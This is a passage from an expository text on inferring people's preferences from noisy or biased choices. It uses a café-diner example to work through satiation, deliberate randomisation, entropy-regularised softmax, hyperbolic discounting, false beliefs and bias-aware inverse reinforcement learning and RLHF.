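Response times do not easily distinguish exploration from a weak preference. In the drift-diffusion model, choices can become more erratic because the running tally drifts more slowly relative to its jitter or because the barriers are closer together. *The dynamics of explore–exploit decisions reveal a signal-to-noise mechanism for random exploration* attributes most of the extra randomness in long games to the slower relative drift. An observer who infers the value gap from the speed of the drift would then mistake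 exploration for a weaker preference. The explanation may differ between people. *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism* links older adults' lower level of random exploration to the barriers instead.

A longer diary would help more. If the cafés stay the same, the diner has less to learn with each visit, and lunches at B should become rarer. A diner who still goes to B three days in ten after a year is probably no longer trying to find out what B is like.

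## Variation as something the agent wants

After a year the diner knows both cafés well, and may go to B because a third lunch in a row at A would be dull. Suppose the diary reads A A B A A B A A B A. The totals are again seven and three, but the diner goes to B only after two lunches in a row at A. The diner may be choosing the better option every day, with values that depend on recent meals.

### Getting tired of A

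McAlister (1981), in *A Dynamic Attribute Satiation Model of Variety Seeking Behavior*, modelled how people tire of what they have just had. Everything a person consumes adds to a stock of its attributes, such as sweetness or caffeine, and the stock fades with time. If the stock of an attribute is I and an option would add x units, the attribute contributes

−w(I + x − x*)²

to the option's value, where x* is the person's ideal stock and w is the attribute's importance.

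Suppose richness is the only attribute the diner cares about. A lunch at A adds one unit and a lunch at B adds none. Half the stock fades each day, the ideal is 1.3, w is 1, and the diner starts with 0.4 units left over from earlier meals.

| Day | Stock before lunch | Value of A | Value of B | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | −0.01 | −0.81 | A |
| 2 | 0.70 | −0.16 | −0.36 | A |
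| 3 | 0.85 | −0.30 | −0.20 | B |
| 4 | 0.43 | −0.02 | −0.77 | A |

Continuing the calculation reproduces the whole diary. The diner will go to A on the eleventh day and B on the twelfth. An observer who assumes softmax choice with fixed values still has a MAP estimate of 0.58, and so assigns A a probability of 64 per cent on both days.

That observer also misjudges the diner's taste. The formula depends on how far x is from x* − I, so somebody who ignores the stock will take x* − I for the ideal. McAlister proves that the estimated importance weight is still correct, but the estimated ideal is too low by the size of the stock at the time. The diner would seem to want 0.9 units of richness on the first day and only 0.45 on the third.

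Adding recent history to the features repairs the prediction. Let h be 1 if the diner's last two lunches were both at A, and 0 otherwise, and let k be the amount by which A's value then falls:

P(A) = σ(d − kh).

The first two lunches can't be used, because the diary does not show what came before them. Of the other eight, the diner ate five at A when h was 0 and three at B when h was 1. With β = 1 and the usual normal prior on both d and k, the MAP estimates are 0.62 for d and 1.13 for k. The observer now predicts a 65 per cent chance that the diner will choose A tomorrow and, if so, a 38 per cent chance of A again the day after.

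Eight lunches can move the estimates only a limited distance from the prior. If the pattern held for thirty, the two predictions would be 80 and 25 per cent, while an observer who assumes fixed values would still predict 65 per cent every day. The softmax rule is the same, but recent meals are now part of the situation in which the diner chooses, as the stamp on the loyalty card was. An observer who adds this feature after reading the diary should test it on later lunches.

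### Soft-drink diaries

People switch between products for several reasons. McAlister describes a student who drank Coke on Monday and Tuesday, Dr Pepper on Wednesday because it was cheap, 7-Up on Thursday for a change, Pepsi on Friday because there was no Coke, and club soda on Saturday to go with Scotch. Only Thursday's choice shows a liking for variety. In experiments that held price and circumstances constant, people still switched. Those who faced unfamiliar products first explored by trying them systematically, and later alternated among their favourites.

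To test the model, McAlister followed 36 business students for 81 days in 1978. Twice a week they ranked ten soft drinks by how much they wanted each at that moment, and listed what they had drunk since the last report. McAlister fitted each student's ideal points and weights to the first 50 days and used them to predict choices over the last 30. The model with stocks predicted more of these choices than two versions that treated every choice as independent. It did so even though McAlister had simply assumed that, for every student and attribute, half of the stock fades each day. However, the stocks covered only soft drinks, so a slice of cake added nothing to a student's stock of sweetness.

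*Satiation and switching* (Sarigöllü, 1998) later used purchase data to estimate the rate of fading. *A Model of Balanced Choice Behavior* keeps the softmax formula, as in the repair above, but lets past consumption change each option's value. It allows a person to seek variety in some attributes and stay loyal to others. *A Model of Stochastic Variety-Seeking* includes choice without memory as a special case, so a researcher can test with data whether history matters.

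### Choosing to leave it to chance

Someone may also want the choice itself to be random. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) tested this with 80 students, who chose between pairs of lotteries. At the end the experimenters paid for one randomly selected choice, so nobody could build up a portfolio of winnings, and the students saw no results during the experiment.

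In one part of the experiment, each question came up several times, far apart and without warning. In another part, seven of the questions came up three times in a row, and the students knew this in advance. If people switch because their mood changes or they misjudge the options, they should give the same answer three times within a few seconds. Yet 71 per cent of the students changed their answer to at least one of these questions, compared with 90 per cent when the repetitions were far apart.

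Nearly all the switching was on questions with no obvious winner. One of these was a choice between an even chance of 10 or 90 tokens and equal chances of 32, 45, 45 and 56. When such questions came in a row, the students typically took seven seconds over the first answer and two over each of the others, which is about as long as it takes to move the mouse. They seem to have made a plan and followed it. Of the 52 students who switched in this part and whose explanations could be clearly classified, 41 said they had switched on purpose, and none called it a mistake. Most of the 41 talked about hedging or spreading risk.

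Agranov and Ortoleva also let the students pay one token, worth five cents, to have the computer toss a coin between the two lotteries. This option was available once for each question. Twenty-nine per cent of the students used it at least once.

Standard expected utility theory cannot explain paying for a coin flip between two options, because the flip's value always lies between theirs. Agranov and Ortoleva favour a model of caution. Suppose one way of weighing the risks values the first lottery at 10 and the second at 4, and another way reverses these values. A cautious person who judges each option by its lower value gives each lottery a 4, but gives an even chance of either about 7, because its value is about the same under both weightings. In their experiment, only one choice counted for payment, so picking one lottery twice and the other once produced a similar mixture for free.

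The result depends on the assumption that hidden influences on choice stay the same for a few seconds. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that a random utility model that draws new utilities for every answer would also fit their data. Telling people that a question will come up three times may also suggest that the experimenter wants different answers.

Adamo and Coricelli, in *Deliberate Stochastic Choice*, repeated the experiment while recording mouse movements. They found that 84 per cent of people switched answers when repetitions were far apart, and 65 per cent did when repetitions came in a row. In the announced repetitions, people moved the mouse indirectly to their first answer and much more directly after that, which again suggests a plan. But when repetitions were far apart, 24 per cent of people also switched on questions where one lottery was better whatever their attitude to risk.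 Hedging cannot explain that, so these people probably made some mistakes.

*Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022) surveys evidence from other settings. German university applicants had to submit several rankings of universities at once, knowing that only one would count, and 14 per cent submitted rankings that conflicted. In a field experiment, potential donors gave 20 per cent more when they could toss a coin between two charities. When people could randomise between a sure amount and an even chance of $20 or nothing, they wanted on average to do so for every sure amount from $5.30 to $12. Early results suggest that people who like to randomise over gains dislike doing so over losses.

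### How much switching is deliberate?

Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, accept that some people like to randomise when they get the chance, but doubt that this explains much ordinary inconsistency. They note that in Agranov and Ortoleva's hard questions the options' expected values differed by at most 7.25 tokens, compared with at least 15 in the easy ones. People may have changed their choices on the hard questions simply because they were close to indifferent.

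Their first experiment included pairs of lotteries in between. In one part, 103 students answered 37 questions four times each, with the repetitions scattered. In the other part, they chose an urn whose four balls set the odds of getting each lottery, so they could ask for any mixture that four answers could produce. Students switched answers and asked for mixtures more often when the estimated values of the lotteries were closer together. But in the 945 cases where a student asked for a mixture, the student's earlier answers matched its proportions only 15 per cent of the time.

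An exact match is a strict test. Someone who chose each answer at random, with probabilities set to the mixture they wanted, would match an even mixture over four answers only 37.5 per cent of the time and a three-to-one mixture 42 per cent of the time. The observed 15 per cent is still far below both figures. Of the students' 337 requests for an even mixture, more than half followed four identical answers to the same question. Since these students did not know that questions would recur, the result is better evidence about everyday inconsistency than about how people choose when they expect repetitions.

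The two groups of researchers largely agree about paid coin flips. In Alós-Ferrer and colleagues' third experiment, 25 per cent of people (56 of 221) bought a flip at least once, close to the 29 per cent that Agranov and Ortoleva had found. But people bought only 4.5 per cent of the flips on sale, so while a fair number will occasionally pay to randomise, very few do it often.

Adeney (2026), in *Motivating Mixtures*, let people use a slider to mix two lotteries in any proportion, and later had them divide the weight, again in any proportion, between one of the original lotteries and the mixture they had made. People who preferred their mixture should have put all the weight on it. They put at least 90 per cent there in only 15 per cent of cases, fewer than the 18 per cent that random slider settings would produce.

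If mixtures instead reflect noisy choice, a person who gave the first lottery 70 per cent of the weight probably prefers it, and should again give it more than half the weight when the alternative is the mixture. About 76 per cent of answers fitted this prediction, but random settings would have fitted it 60 to 69 per cent of the time. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against a taste for mixtures than for any particular kind of noise.

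### Softmax as an exact optimum

Softmax choice can itself be the best possible behaviour for an agent that gains something from spreading its choices. Suppose the agent chooses the probabilities p_i of its options so as to maximise

Σ p_i u_i + (1/β) H(p), where H(p) = −Σ p_i ln p_i.

The first term is expected value and H is entropy. The probabilities must sum to 1, so we attach a multiplier λ to that condition and set the derivative with respect to each p_i to zero:

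u_i − (1/β)(ln p_i + 1) − λ = 0.

Solving for p_i gives exp(βu_i) times the same constant for every option, which is the softmax formula. This is the only maximum because entropy is strictly concave. Substituting it back gives a total of (1/β) ln Σ exp(βu_i), the smoothed maximum that appeared earlier for sequential choices.

If β = 1 and the agent values A at 0.85 and B at 0, going to A every day scores 0.85 and splitting the lunches evenly scores 1.12. Going to A 70 per cent of the time scores 1.21, the highest possible. Jeon et al. and Ziebart et al. also maximised entropy, but to limit what the observer assumes. Here the entropy is part of what the agent maximises, and there are at least three ways to understand it.

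The entropy term, taken literally, means that the agent likes variety. Economists call the general form perturbed utility, and Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki analysed it in 2015. Agranov and Ortoleva count that model among those in which people randomise on purpose. This liking for variety differs from satiation. An agent that maximises this sum is content to draw each lunch independently, even if A comes up five times running, whereas the satiated diner wants B after two lunches at A.

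The entropy term can also represent the effort of deciding. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, summarise an argument of this kind by Ortega and Braun, in which an agent starts out indifferent between its actions and spends effort to find out which are better. The penalty for this effort is proportional to the relative entropy between the agent's final and initial probabilities, a measure of how far they have moved. With n options and equal initial probabilities, the relative entropy is ln n − H(p). Subtracting the penalty is therefore the same as adding the entropy term, apart from a constant, and the best choice probabilities are again softmax.

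For the diner, moving from an even split to 70 per cent at A raises expected value by 0.17 and adds a penalty of 0.08. Going from 70 to 100 per cent would raise expected value by another 0.25 but add 0.61 to the penalty, so the diner stops at 70. If the diner starts from a habit instead of an even split, the final odds of choosing A are the habitual odds multiplied by exp(βd). Somebody who habitually goes to B three times as often as to A would choose A 44 per cent of the time, and an observer who assumed an even start would conclude that this person slightly prefers B.

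Matějka and McKay (2015) also derive the starting probabilities, using a model of attention. The agent does not know the options' values, and gathering information lowers its payoff in proportion to how much uncertainty the information removes. Its choices then follow a softmax weighted by how often it picks each option on average. If an exact copy of an option is added, the two together are chosen as often as the original was alone, so adding the red bus takes no passengers from the car.

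Finally, a modeller may include the term only because it makes the mathematics easier. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) presents the same optimisation, with a penalty for moving away from a default policy, as a basis for several ways of training language models. A developer can add such a penalty to limit how far training changes a model without believing that anybody enjoys variety or finds decisions effortful.

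### Whether to book the table

The assistant that offers to book A every day would again help some diners and harm others. If booking is free and effortless, a diner with β = 1 and a gap of 0.85, who goes to A 70 per cent of the time, gains or loses as follows.

| Why the diner sometimes goes to B | Effect of the bookings, per lunch |
|---|---|
| The diner likes variety | −0.36 |
| Deciding is costly | +0.34 |
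| The lunches at B are mistakes | +0.25 |

The bookings help most when deciding takes effort, because they spare the diner both that effort and the lunches at B. A diner who likes variety loses as much from the bookings as one who has hidden reasons for going to B. Anyone who uses softmax only for convenience still has to find out which explanation is true before giving advice.

Choice frequencies cannot distinguish these explanations, but other data could. Satiation would produce a pattern in the order of the lunches, while the entropy model with fixed values predicts none. More time or a clearer comparison of the menus should reduce switching if deciding takes effort, but should make little difference if the diner likes variety. A coin flip is a poor test because it both provides variety and lets people avoid deciding. About a tenth of Agranov and Ortoleva's deliberate switchers mentioned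 wanting to delegate the decision. The offer of a free booking is a better test, because a diner who finds deciding an effort should accept it, while one who likes variety should pay to avoid it.

Raising the stakes tests whether the entropy term has a fixed size. With a gap of 0.85, a softmax agent asked the same question three times changes its answer at least once 63 per cent of the time. With a gap ten times as large, it changes its answer less than 0.1 per cent of the time. When Agranov and Ortoleva multiplied the payments for one hard question by ten, 13 of 26 students (50 per cent) still switched, compared with 45 per cent in the main experiment. Some of the 26 may have been close to indifferent at any stakes, but the result fits poorly with a fixed liking for variety or a fixed cost of deciding. Hedging could still explain the switching, because the stakes grow under both ways of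 weighing the risks.

Adeney concludes that giving people the option they choose most often will probably serve them better than giving them a mixture in the proportions of their past choices. That advice suits choices between lotteries, where only one result is paid and people don't tire of winning, but it would be bad for the diner who tires of A. Eating there every day would raise the stock of richness to 2 after each lunch and increase the average daily shortfall in value from about 0.13 to 0.49.

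An assistant that knew why this diner switches could do better than preserve the switching. A third café whose lunches added 0.65 units of richness could keep the stock at 1.3 after every meal. The diner would soon stop switching and eat only there, because they wanted a moderately rich lunch, which neither A nor B served.

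## Variation as systematic bias: departures that follow a pattern

Suppose café B puts fresh pastries in its window, and errands take the diner past it on three of the ten days. The diner sets out for A every day, but on those three days gives in to the pastries and regrets it afterwards. If these lunches are errors, they don't average out, because their cause recurs. If the errands led past B on seven days out of ten, the diner would eat there seven times. An observer who assumed softmax choice with fixed values, β = 1 and the usual normal prior would then estimate a value gap of 0.58 in favour of B by MAP, compared with 0.85 from the record alone, and a longer record with the same pattern would make the observer more confident that the diner prefers B.

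*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of somebody who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that treats departures from the best choice as random noise might predict this person's behaviour well and still get their values wrong. Evans and colleagues instead model two causes of such departures, false beliefs and time inconsistency (making plans and later abandoning them).

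### The donut store on the way

Hyperbolic discounting models time inconsistency by dividing a reward that is d steps away by 1 + kd, where k sets how impatient the agent is. With k = 1 and steps of a day, the agent takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. When day 30 arrives, it switches to the $100. An agent with a constant discount factor never reverses its preference this way, because each extra day of delay shrinks every reward by the same proportion.

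In the main example, two agents look for lunch in a small town with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two identical donut stores. Alice takes the shortest path to the café, which passes the second donut store, and stops there for a donut. Her route is inefficient whatever she wanted, since the first donut store was closer to where she started. Beth reaches the café by a longer route that avoids the second donut store.

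A made-up example shows how hyperbolic discounting produces both paths. Suppose a donut is worth 10 and a meal at the café is worth 19. The first donut store is 5 steps from the start, the second is 6, and the café is 8 steps away by the short route or 10 by the long one. With k = 1, the discounted values are as follows.

| Destination | Value at the start | Value one step from the second donut store |
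|---|---|---|
| First donut store | 1.67 | – |
| Second donut store | 1.43 | 5.00 |
| Café, short route | 2.11 | 4.75 |
| Café, long route | 1.73 | – |

Alice is what economists call a naive agent. At the start she prefers the café and expects to keep preferring it, but one step from the donut store she changes her mind. Beth, a sophisticated agent, predicts that on the short route she would give in and end up with a donut worth 1.43, so she takes the long one.

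The paths also limit what each agent's values could be. If neither makes random errors, the café must be worth between 15 and 20 to Alice. Below 15 she would have gone straight to the first donut store, and above 20 she would have walked past the second. Beth's detour implies a value between about 18.3 and 20. She also gave up time to keep herself away from the donuts, which is evidence that Alice's path does not provide.

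In Evans and colleagues' model, the observer starts with uniform priors and computes a joint posterior over the agent's utilities, its beliefs about which places are open, its type (naive, sophisticated or consistent), its discount rate and its level of softmax noise. Given Alice's path, the posterior favours either a naive agent or a very noisy one. If the noodle shop is closed, Beth's path could also mean that she wanted noodles, found the shop shut and settled for the café. An observer who thinks Beth believed the shop was open should therefore also think she likes noodles.

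### Comparison with human judges

Evans and colleagues checked these inferences against people's judgements. In one experiment, 120 people who had already seen the agent show a preference for the café rated temptation as the best explanation of both paths, ahead of a wish for variety or a liking for long walks. In a second experiment, people without this background wrote their own explanations. False beliefs and simple preferences came ahead of temptation. Alice, for example, might not have known that the first donut store was open. The model also ranked temptation lower, because temptation explains the paths only if the utilities lie in a narrow range.

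In the third experiment, an agent chose a donut store twice and the café once. The model gave a 59 per cent probability that the agent preferred the café, because it took Beth's detour on the way there. Counting choices would instead suggest that it preferred donuts. Of 50 human judges, 54 per cent chose the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. That is close to an even split, but it still differs from what counting would suggest. Agreement between the model and the judges is weak evidence that either is right, and Evans and colleagues call for other standards of comparison.

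### Good plans from false beliefs

People can also be wrong about what their actions will do. Suppose café B has ended its loyalty scheme, but the price-conscious diner still expects each paid lunch to earn a free one. With β = 1, the diner goes to B 55 per cent of the time. An observer who knows the scheme has ended would infer from this share that the diner slightly prefers B's ordinary lunch, although the diner actually prefers A's by 0.5.

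Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, estimate such beliefs to correct for them. They watch a person perform tasks with known rewards and find the beliefs that make the person's actions most probable under softmax choice. They then use these beliefs to interpret the person's actions in new tasks. The method needs several known tasks, because an observer could explain behaviour in a single task by supposing that the person thinks every action leads to the goal. In a simulated grid, maximum entropy IRL failed to learn the reward under the assumption that the agent understood its surroundings, but succeeded with the estimated beliefs.

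They also asked 12 people to land a simulated spacecraft. The players behaved as though gravity were weaker than it was, and their estimated beliefs matched a slower version of the game. The software then inferred where each player was trying to go and chose the action that would take them there. Players landed more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25. However, the assistance also reduced average speed by 30 per cent, which might help any beginner, and Reddy and colleagues compared it only with unassisted play.

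The same problem affects people's feedback on a robot. Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, point out that people may judge a robot's behaviour based on a mistaken idea of what it can do, which misleads an observer who learns from those judgements.

Without tasks whose rewards are known, it is hard to distinguish a strong desire from false optimism. A diner who keeps returning to B may love free lunches or may overestimate the chance of getting one. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduce this ambiguity with a prior. Their MAP estimate maximises the average of

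ln π(a | s) + λ ln P̂(s′ | s, a),

where π is the agent's predicted policy and P̂ is its supposed belief about which state comes next. The first term rewards explanations that fit the agent's actions, and the second rewards beliefs that fit what actually happened. A high λ means the observer thinks the agent understands its surroundings well, so any odd behaviour has to come from unusual rewards.

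People may also fail to think of something they know. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models a driver who plans using only the objects they notice. A driver with a strong tendency to ignore ice crosses two icy patches and risks sliding into parked cars. An observer who assumed the driver noticed everything might conclude that the driver hardly minds a crash. Banerjee and colleagues tried to infer such tendencies from the behavior of 1,000 simulated drivers. A tendency to ignore traffic cones was easier to identify than a tendency to ignore parked cars, because the penalty for hitting a parked car was so large that drivers usually noticed the cars anyway.

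### Biases as changes to the Bellman equation

Chan, Critch and Dragan give a common form to many biases by changing the equation that defines good planning. The Bellman equation states that the value of a state is what the agent can expect from its best action there:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

For each action a, the agent considers every state s′ that might follow. It adds the immediate reward r to the value of that next state, discounted by γ, and averages the totals, weighted by the probabilities P. It then takes the action with the highest average. Since V appears on both sides of the equation, the usual solution is to start with a guess for V and apply the equation repeatedly until the values stop changing.

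Each part of the equation can go wrong in its own way.

| Part of the equation | Bias | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum over actions | Softmax choice | Sometimes takes worse actions |
| Probabilities P | Illusion of control | Treats likely outcomes as nearly certain |
| Probabilities P | Optimism or pessimism | Overestimates the chance of good or bad outcomes |
| Reward r | Prospect bias | Responds less and less to larger amounts, and weighs losses and gains differently |
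| Sum of present and future reward | Extremal bias | Cares about the most intense moment instead of the total |
| Discount factor γ | Myopic discounting | Gives later rewards too little weight |
| Number of repetitions | Short horizon | Ignores everything beyond a fixed number of steps |
| Form of discounting | Hyperbolic discounting | Discounts the near future more steeply than the far future |

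Each bias has a parameter that sets its strength. An agent with the illusion of control raises all probabilities to the power n and rescales them to add up to 1. With n = 2 and two possible outcomes, an 80 per cent chance becomes 94 per cent. All the agents except the softmax agent always take the action that looks best to them, so their departures from good planning are entirely systematic.

### When a bias reveals more

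To compare these biases, Chan and colleagues used the 20 random problems already mentioned. Each state offered two actions, and every action led to one of two states at random. Three of the ten states carried rewards, and each reward could take four sizes, which gave the 64 candidate reward functions. The observer saw 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour and computed the exact posterior. An observer who ignored the behaviour would have a log loss of ln 64 (about 4.16).

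Chan and colleagues first assumed that the observer knew the agent's bias and its strength. After 30 steps, every bias except prospect bias had at least one setting that revealed more about the rewards than perfect rationality did. Optimism revealed the most, followed by the illusion of control with n = 0.1 and then softmax with β = 10. Despite the bias's name, an agent with n = 0.1 underestimates its control, treating an 80 per cent chance as 53 per cent. They chose the best setting for each bias from the same results, which somewhat overstates how much the biased agents reveal.

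In a small grid of ice, holes and two reward cells, a bias can make an agent's rewards easier to infer. When one reward is worth 4 and the other 0 or 1, a rational agent always goes around a hole towards the larger reward, so its path does not reveal whether the smaller one is worth 0 or 1. An agent that looks only five steps ahead goes to the smaller reward if it is worth 1 but not if it is worth 0. Chan and colleagues prove that this kind of advantage can be arbitrarily large for softmax choice.

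In the driving test, a simulated car tried to merge between two slower cars. The driver planned 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead, took the first step and planned again. The observer knew this horizon and had to infer how much the driver cared about speed, choosing among four candidate weights.

| Planning horizon | Log loss | Typical probability given to the true weight |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% |
| 5 | 0.824 | 44% |
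| 3 | 0.690 | 50% |

With four equally likely weights, an observer who knew nothing would have a log loss of ln 4, or 1.386. The driver with the longest horizon therefore revealed almost nothing, merging in much the same way whatever the weight. With a shorter horizon, drivers who cared enough about speed overtook the car in front by leaving the road. The log losses are almost exactly what we would expect if one of the four weights produced this manoeuvre at horizon 5 and two did at horizon 3. In that case, the observer could tell whether a driver was in the group that left the road, but could not distinguish drivers within a group.

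A second inference method, which returns a single set of weights, gave similar results. The cosine similarity between the estimated and true weights, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, rose from 0.350 at horizon 7 to 0.999 at horizon 3. But Chan and colleagues started the search at the true weights, so an observer who didn't know them would probably get worse results.

### When the choices mislead

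In a second set of tests, the observer did not know about the bias and assumed softmax choice with β = 10. Its inferences became much worse. Assuming the wrong rule affected them far more than which bias was present, and the observer could do worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. The driving test gave the same result.

Chan and colleagues explain one such failure in the grid. A short-sighted agent, which can plan at most four steps ahead, has a reward nearby at the bottom and another further away at the top. It goes to the bottom reward without considering the top one. The observer assumes that the agent considered both and concludes that the bottom reward cannot be much smaller than the top one. Suppose the bottom reward is really worth 1 and the top one 4. If we ignore the delay and the risk of slipping, a softmax agent with β = 10 would choose the bottom reward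 about once in ten trillion attempts, so the observer would practically rule out the true values after a single trip.

In the loyalty card example, inferring a preference can be worse than inferring nothing. Suppose the diner thinks only about today's lunch. The price-conscious diner then goes to A, where lunch is worth 0.5 more, and never earns a stamp. The diner who ignores prices also goes to A. Five lunches at A therefore don't help distinguish the two, and an observer who knew the diner was short-sighted would leave the probabilities at 50 per cent each. But an observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 expects the price-conscious diner to collect stamps at B, and so treats every lunch at A as evidence that the diner ignores prices.

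| Assumed β | Probability that the diner ignores prices | Log loss, averaged over the two diners |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (lunches ignored) | 50% | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 59% | 0.71 |
| 1 | 84% | 1.00 |
| 10 | 99.998% | 5.53 |

A lower β limits the damage, but no positive β does better than ignoring the lunches.

The observer's model of the bias does not have to be exact. In many of Chan and colleagues' tests, an observer who knew the kind of bias but not its strength still did much better than one who assumed softmax. So did an observer who mistook a short horizon for a low discount factor, or the reverse. Knowing only that the diner is short-sighted may therefore be enough to avoid the worst errors.

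### Softmax with a fitted β

Ghosal and colleagues judged softmax more favourably. They used three of the same biases (myopic discounting, extremal bias, and optimism or pessimism) in a grid of coloured tiles, but their simulated people also made random errors, choosing by softmax with β = 1 according to their biased values. One observer assumed β = 1, a second fitted β to feedback on known rewards, and a third was given the exact bias, so it alone had a correct model of the person.

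They measured normalised regret, which is 0 if a plan based on the inferred reward is as good as the best plan and 1 if it is no better than acting at random. For demonstrations, fitting β reduced regret under myopia and extremal bias, but using the true model of the bias often reduced it much further. When a person had both biases, average regret was 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 with the true model. The uncertainty around these averages was about 0.1, so the gap between the last two could be due to chance.

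Fitting β helps because a biased person makes larger mistakes than the default β allows for, and a lower β makes the observer treat each mistake as weaker evidence of what the person prefers. Ghosal and colleagues found that, for myopic demonstrations, lowering the default from 1 to 0.5 worked nearly as well as fitting β, while raising it to 5 worked worse. Fitting also helped with myopic comparisons, but it made little difference for decisions about when to stop a robot.

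Measuring β on known rewards did not help with optimism, because the best-fitting value varied a lot from one reward function to another and so did not carry over well to unknown rewards. Under strong optimism, softmax also fitted the behaviour poorly whatever the reward. Softmax fitted extremely myopic behaviour closely, but the fit was equally good for nearly all the candidate rewards, so the observer could not tell which was right.

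The short-sighted diner presents a similar problem. Suppose an experimenter tells the diner to act on the price-conscious weights half the time and on the price-ignoring weights the other half. The diner goes to A every time, which looks correct in one case and mistaken in the other. The best-fitting β is about 2.1, and with that value, five ordinary lunches would make the observer 96 per cent sure that the diner ignores prices. The average log loss would be 1.64, which is worse than with the default β of 1.

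The user study tested real people, whose biases nobody had specified. Seven people each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known reward functions. Ghosal and colleagues fitted β on four of these and inferred the fifth, which gave 35 trials. Fitting β gave a statistically significant improvement for demonstrations (p = 0.02) and when the robot could choose which feedback to ask for (p = 0.0001), but not for comparisons (p = 0.34). Since the 35 trials came from only seven people, the first two results may be less certain than the p-values suggest. Participants had to steer at six steps per second, and kept sliding if they did not react in time. Many of their mistakes may have been slips that softmax describes reasonably well, so the study is weaker evidence about biases in planning.

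### How far the two results conflict

Chan and colleagues conclude that researchers should probably stop assuming rationality, while Ghosal and colleagues conclude that softmax is useful even for biased people. Differences in what they tested explain most of the disagreement. Chan and colleagues fixed β at 10 rather than fitting it, and Ghosal and colleagues' results imply that such a high value would do badly with agents who make mistakes that lose a lot of reward.

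The measures differ too. Log loss has no upper limit, so a few confident errors can dominate the average. Regret depends only on the quality of the resulting plan, and an observer who is sure of the wrong weights may still choose the right café. Ghosal and colleagues also did not compare their observers with one who kept the prior. Their finding that a fitted β beats a default of 1 is therefore compatible with Chan and colleagues' finding that softmax can be worse than no inference.

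Both groups found that inference was best when the observer knew the bias, and this knowledge can matter a lot when the bias is optimism. In Chan and colleagues' random problems, optimism was the most informative bias for an observer who knew about it. In Ghosal and colleagues' grid, it was the only bias for which fitting β brought no improvement. An observer can use a fitted β to judge how far to trust the choices, but needs a model of the bias to use a pattern of mistakes as evidence about values.

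### A lower β for suspicious answers

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving each answer its own β. It uses a language model to estimate the probability that a cognitive bias influenced a person's answer, and lowers β when that probability is high. One of its examples is the Linda problem. After reading about a politically active philosophy graduate, most people judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

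In one experiment, language models were trained on simulated labels that favoured the biased answer over the correct one three times out of four. With fixed values of β between 0.1 and 1, the trained model gave the correct answer about 1.7 per cent of the time on the larger of two datasets. With a separate β for each label, it did so 67.6 per cent of the time, compared with 42.4 per cent before training.

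No fixed β could have solved this problem. If three labels out of four favour the biased answer, the best-fitting gap is (ln 3)/β in its favour, and changing β alters the size of the gap but not its direction. Now let the correct label have rationality β_c and the three biased ones β_b. The log likelihood of a gap d in favour of the correct answer is

ln σ(β_c d) + 3 ln σ(−β_b d),

and its slope at d = 0 is (β_c − 3β_b)/2. The correct answer therefore comes out ahead if β_c is more than three times β_b.

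This is no longer a decision rule in the usual sense, because β depends on which answer the person gave and the probabilities of the two possible answers therefore do not add up to 1. With β values of 1 and 0.1 and a gap of 1, they add up to 1.21. In effect, the method gives less weight to answers that the language model rates as unreliable, so it can work only where the language model detects the bias. Compared with a fixed β, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 kinds of bias that the model detected more than 85 per cent of the time, but by at most one point for the four that it detected less than 55 per cent of the time.

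Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule what people say they prefer risks paternalism. Their defence is that they do so only where long-running psychological research has found that people choose less rationally. A judge can recognise a mistake in the Linda problem because it has a correct answer, but there is no correct answer to whether the diner should have gone in for a pastry. An observer who calls the choice a bias has already decided that the diner's plan for lunch counts for more than what the diner wanted at the window.

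## What the prior does, and whether the most probable answer is the right one to report

An observer who infers a diner's values must choose a prior as well as a decision rule. The café calculations so far used a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1. With only ten lunches as evidence, another prior gives a noticeably different answer. The observer must also decide how to summarise the posterior, and researchers disagree about whether its highest point is the best value to report.

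### One record, several priors

With β = 1 and a normal prior of variance v, the condition for the MAP estimate is

7 − 10σ(d) − d/v = 0.

The last term pulls the estimate towards zero, more strongly when v is small. A Laplace prior has a density proportional to exp(−|d|/b), which peaks sharply at zero and has a width set by the scale b. For positive gaps, the Laplace prior replaces d/v with a constant pull of 1/b. The table shows the MAP estimate of the gap for the diner's record and two other records.

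| Prior on the gap | A on 7 of 10 days | A on 70 of 100 days | A on 10 of 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, without limits | 0.85 | 0.85 | Infinite |
| Normal, variance 4 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 2.65 |
| Normal, variance 1 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 1.63 |
| Normal, variance 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 0.41 | 0.80 | 2.20 |
| Laplace, scale 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.39 |

After a hundred lunches, the different priors give nearly the same estimate. The estimates differ most for the diner who goes to A ten times out of ten, because the likelihood σ(d)^10 keeps rising as the gap d grows. Those visits rule out a strong preference for B, but only the prior keeps the estimate finite.

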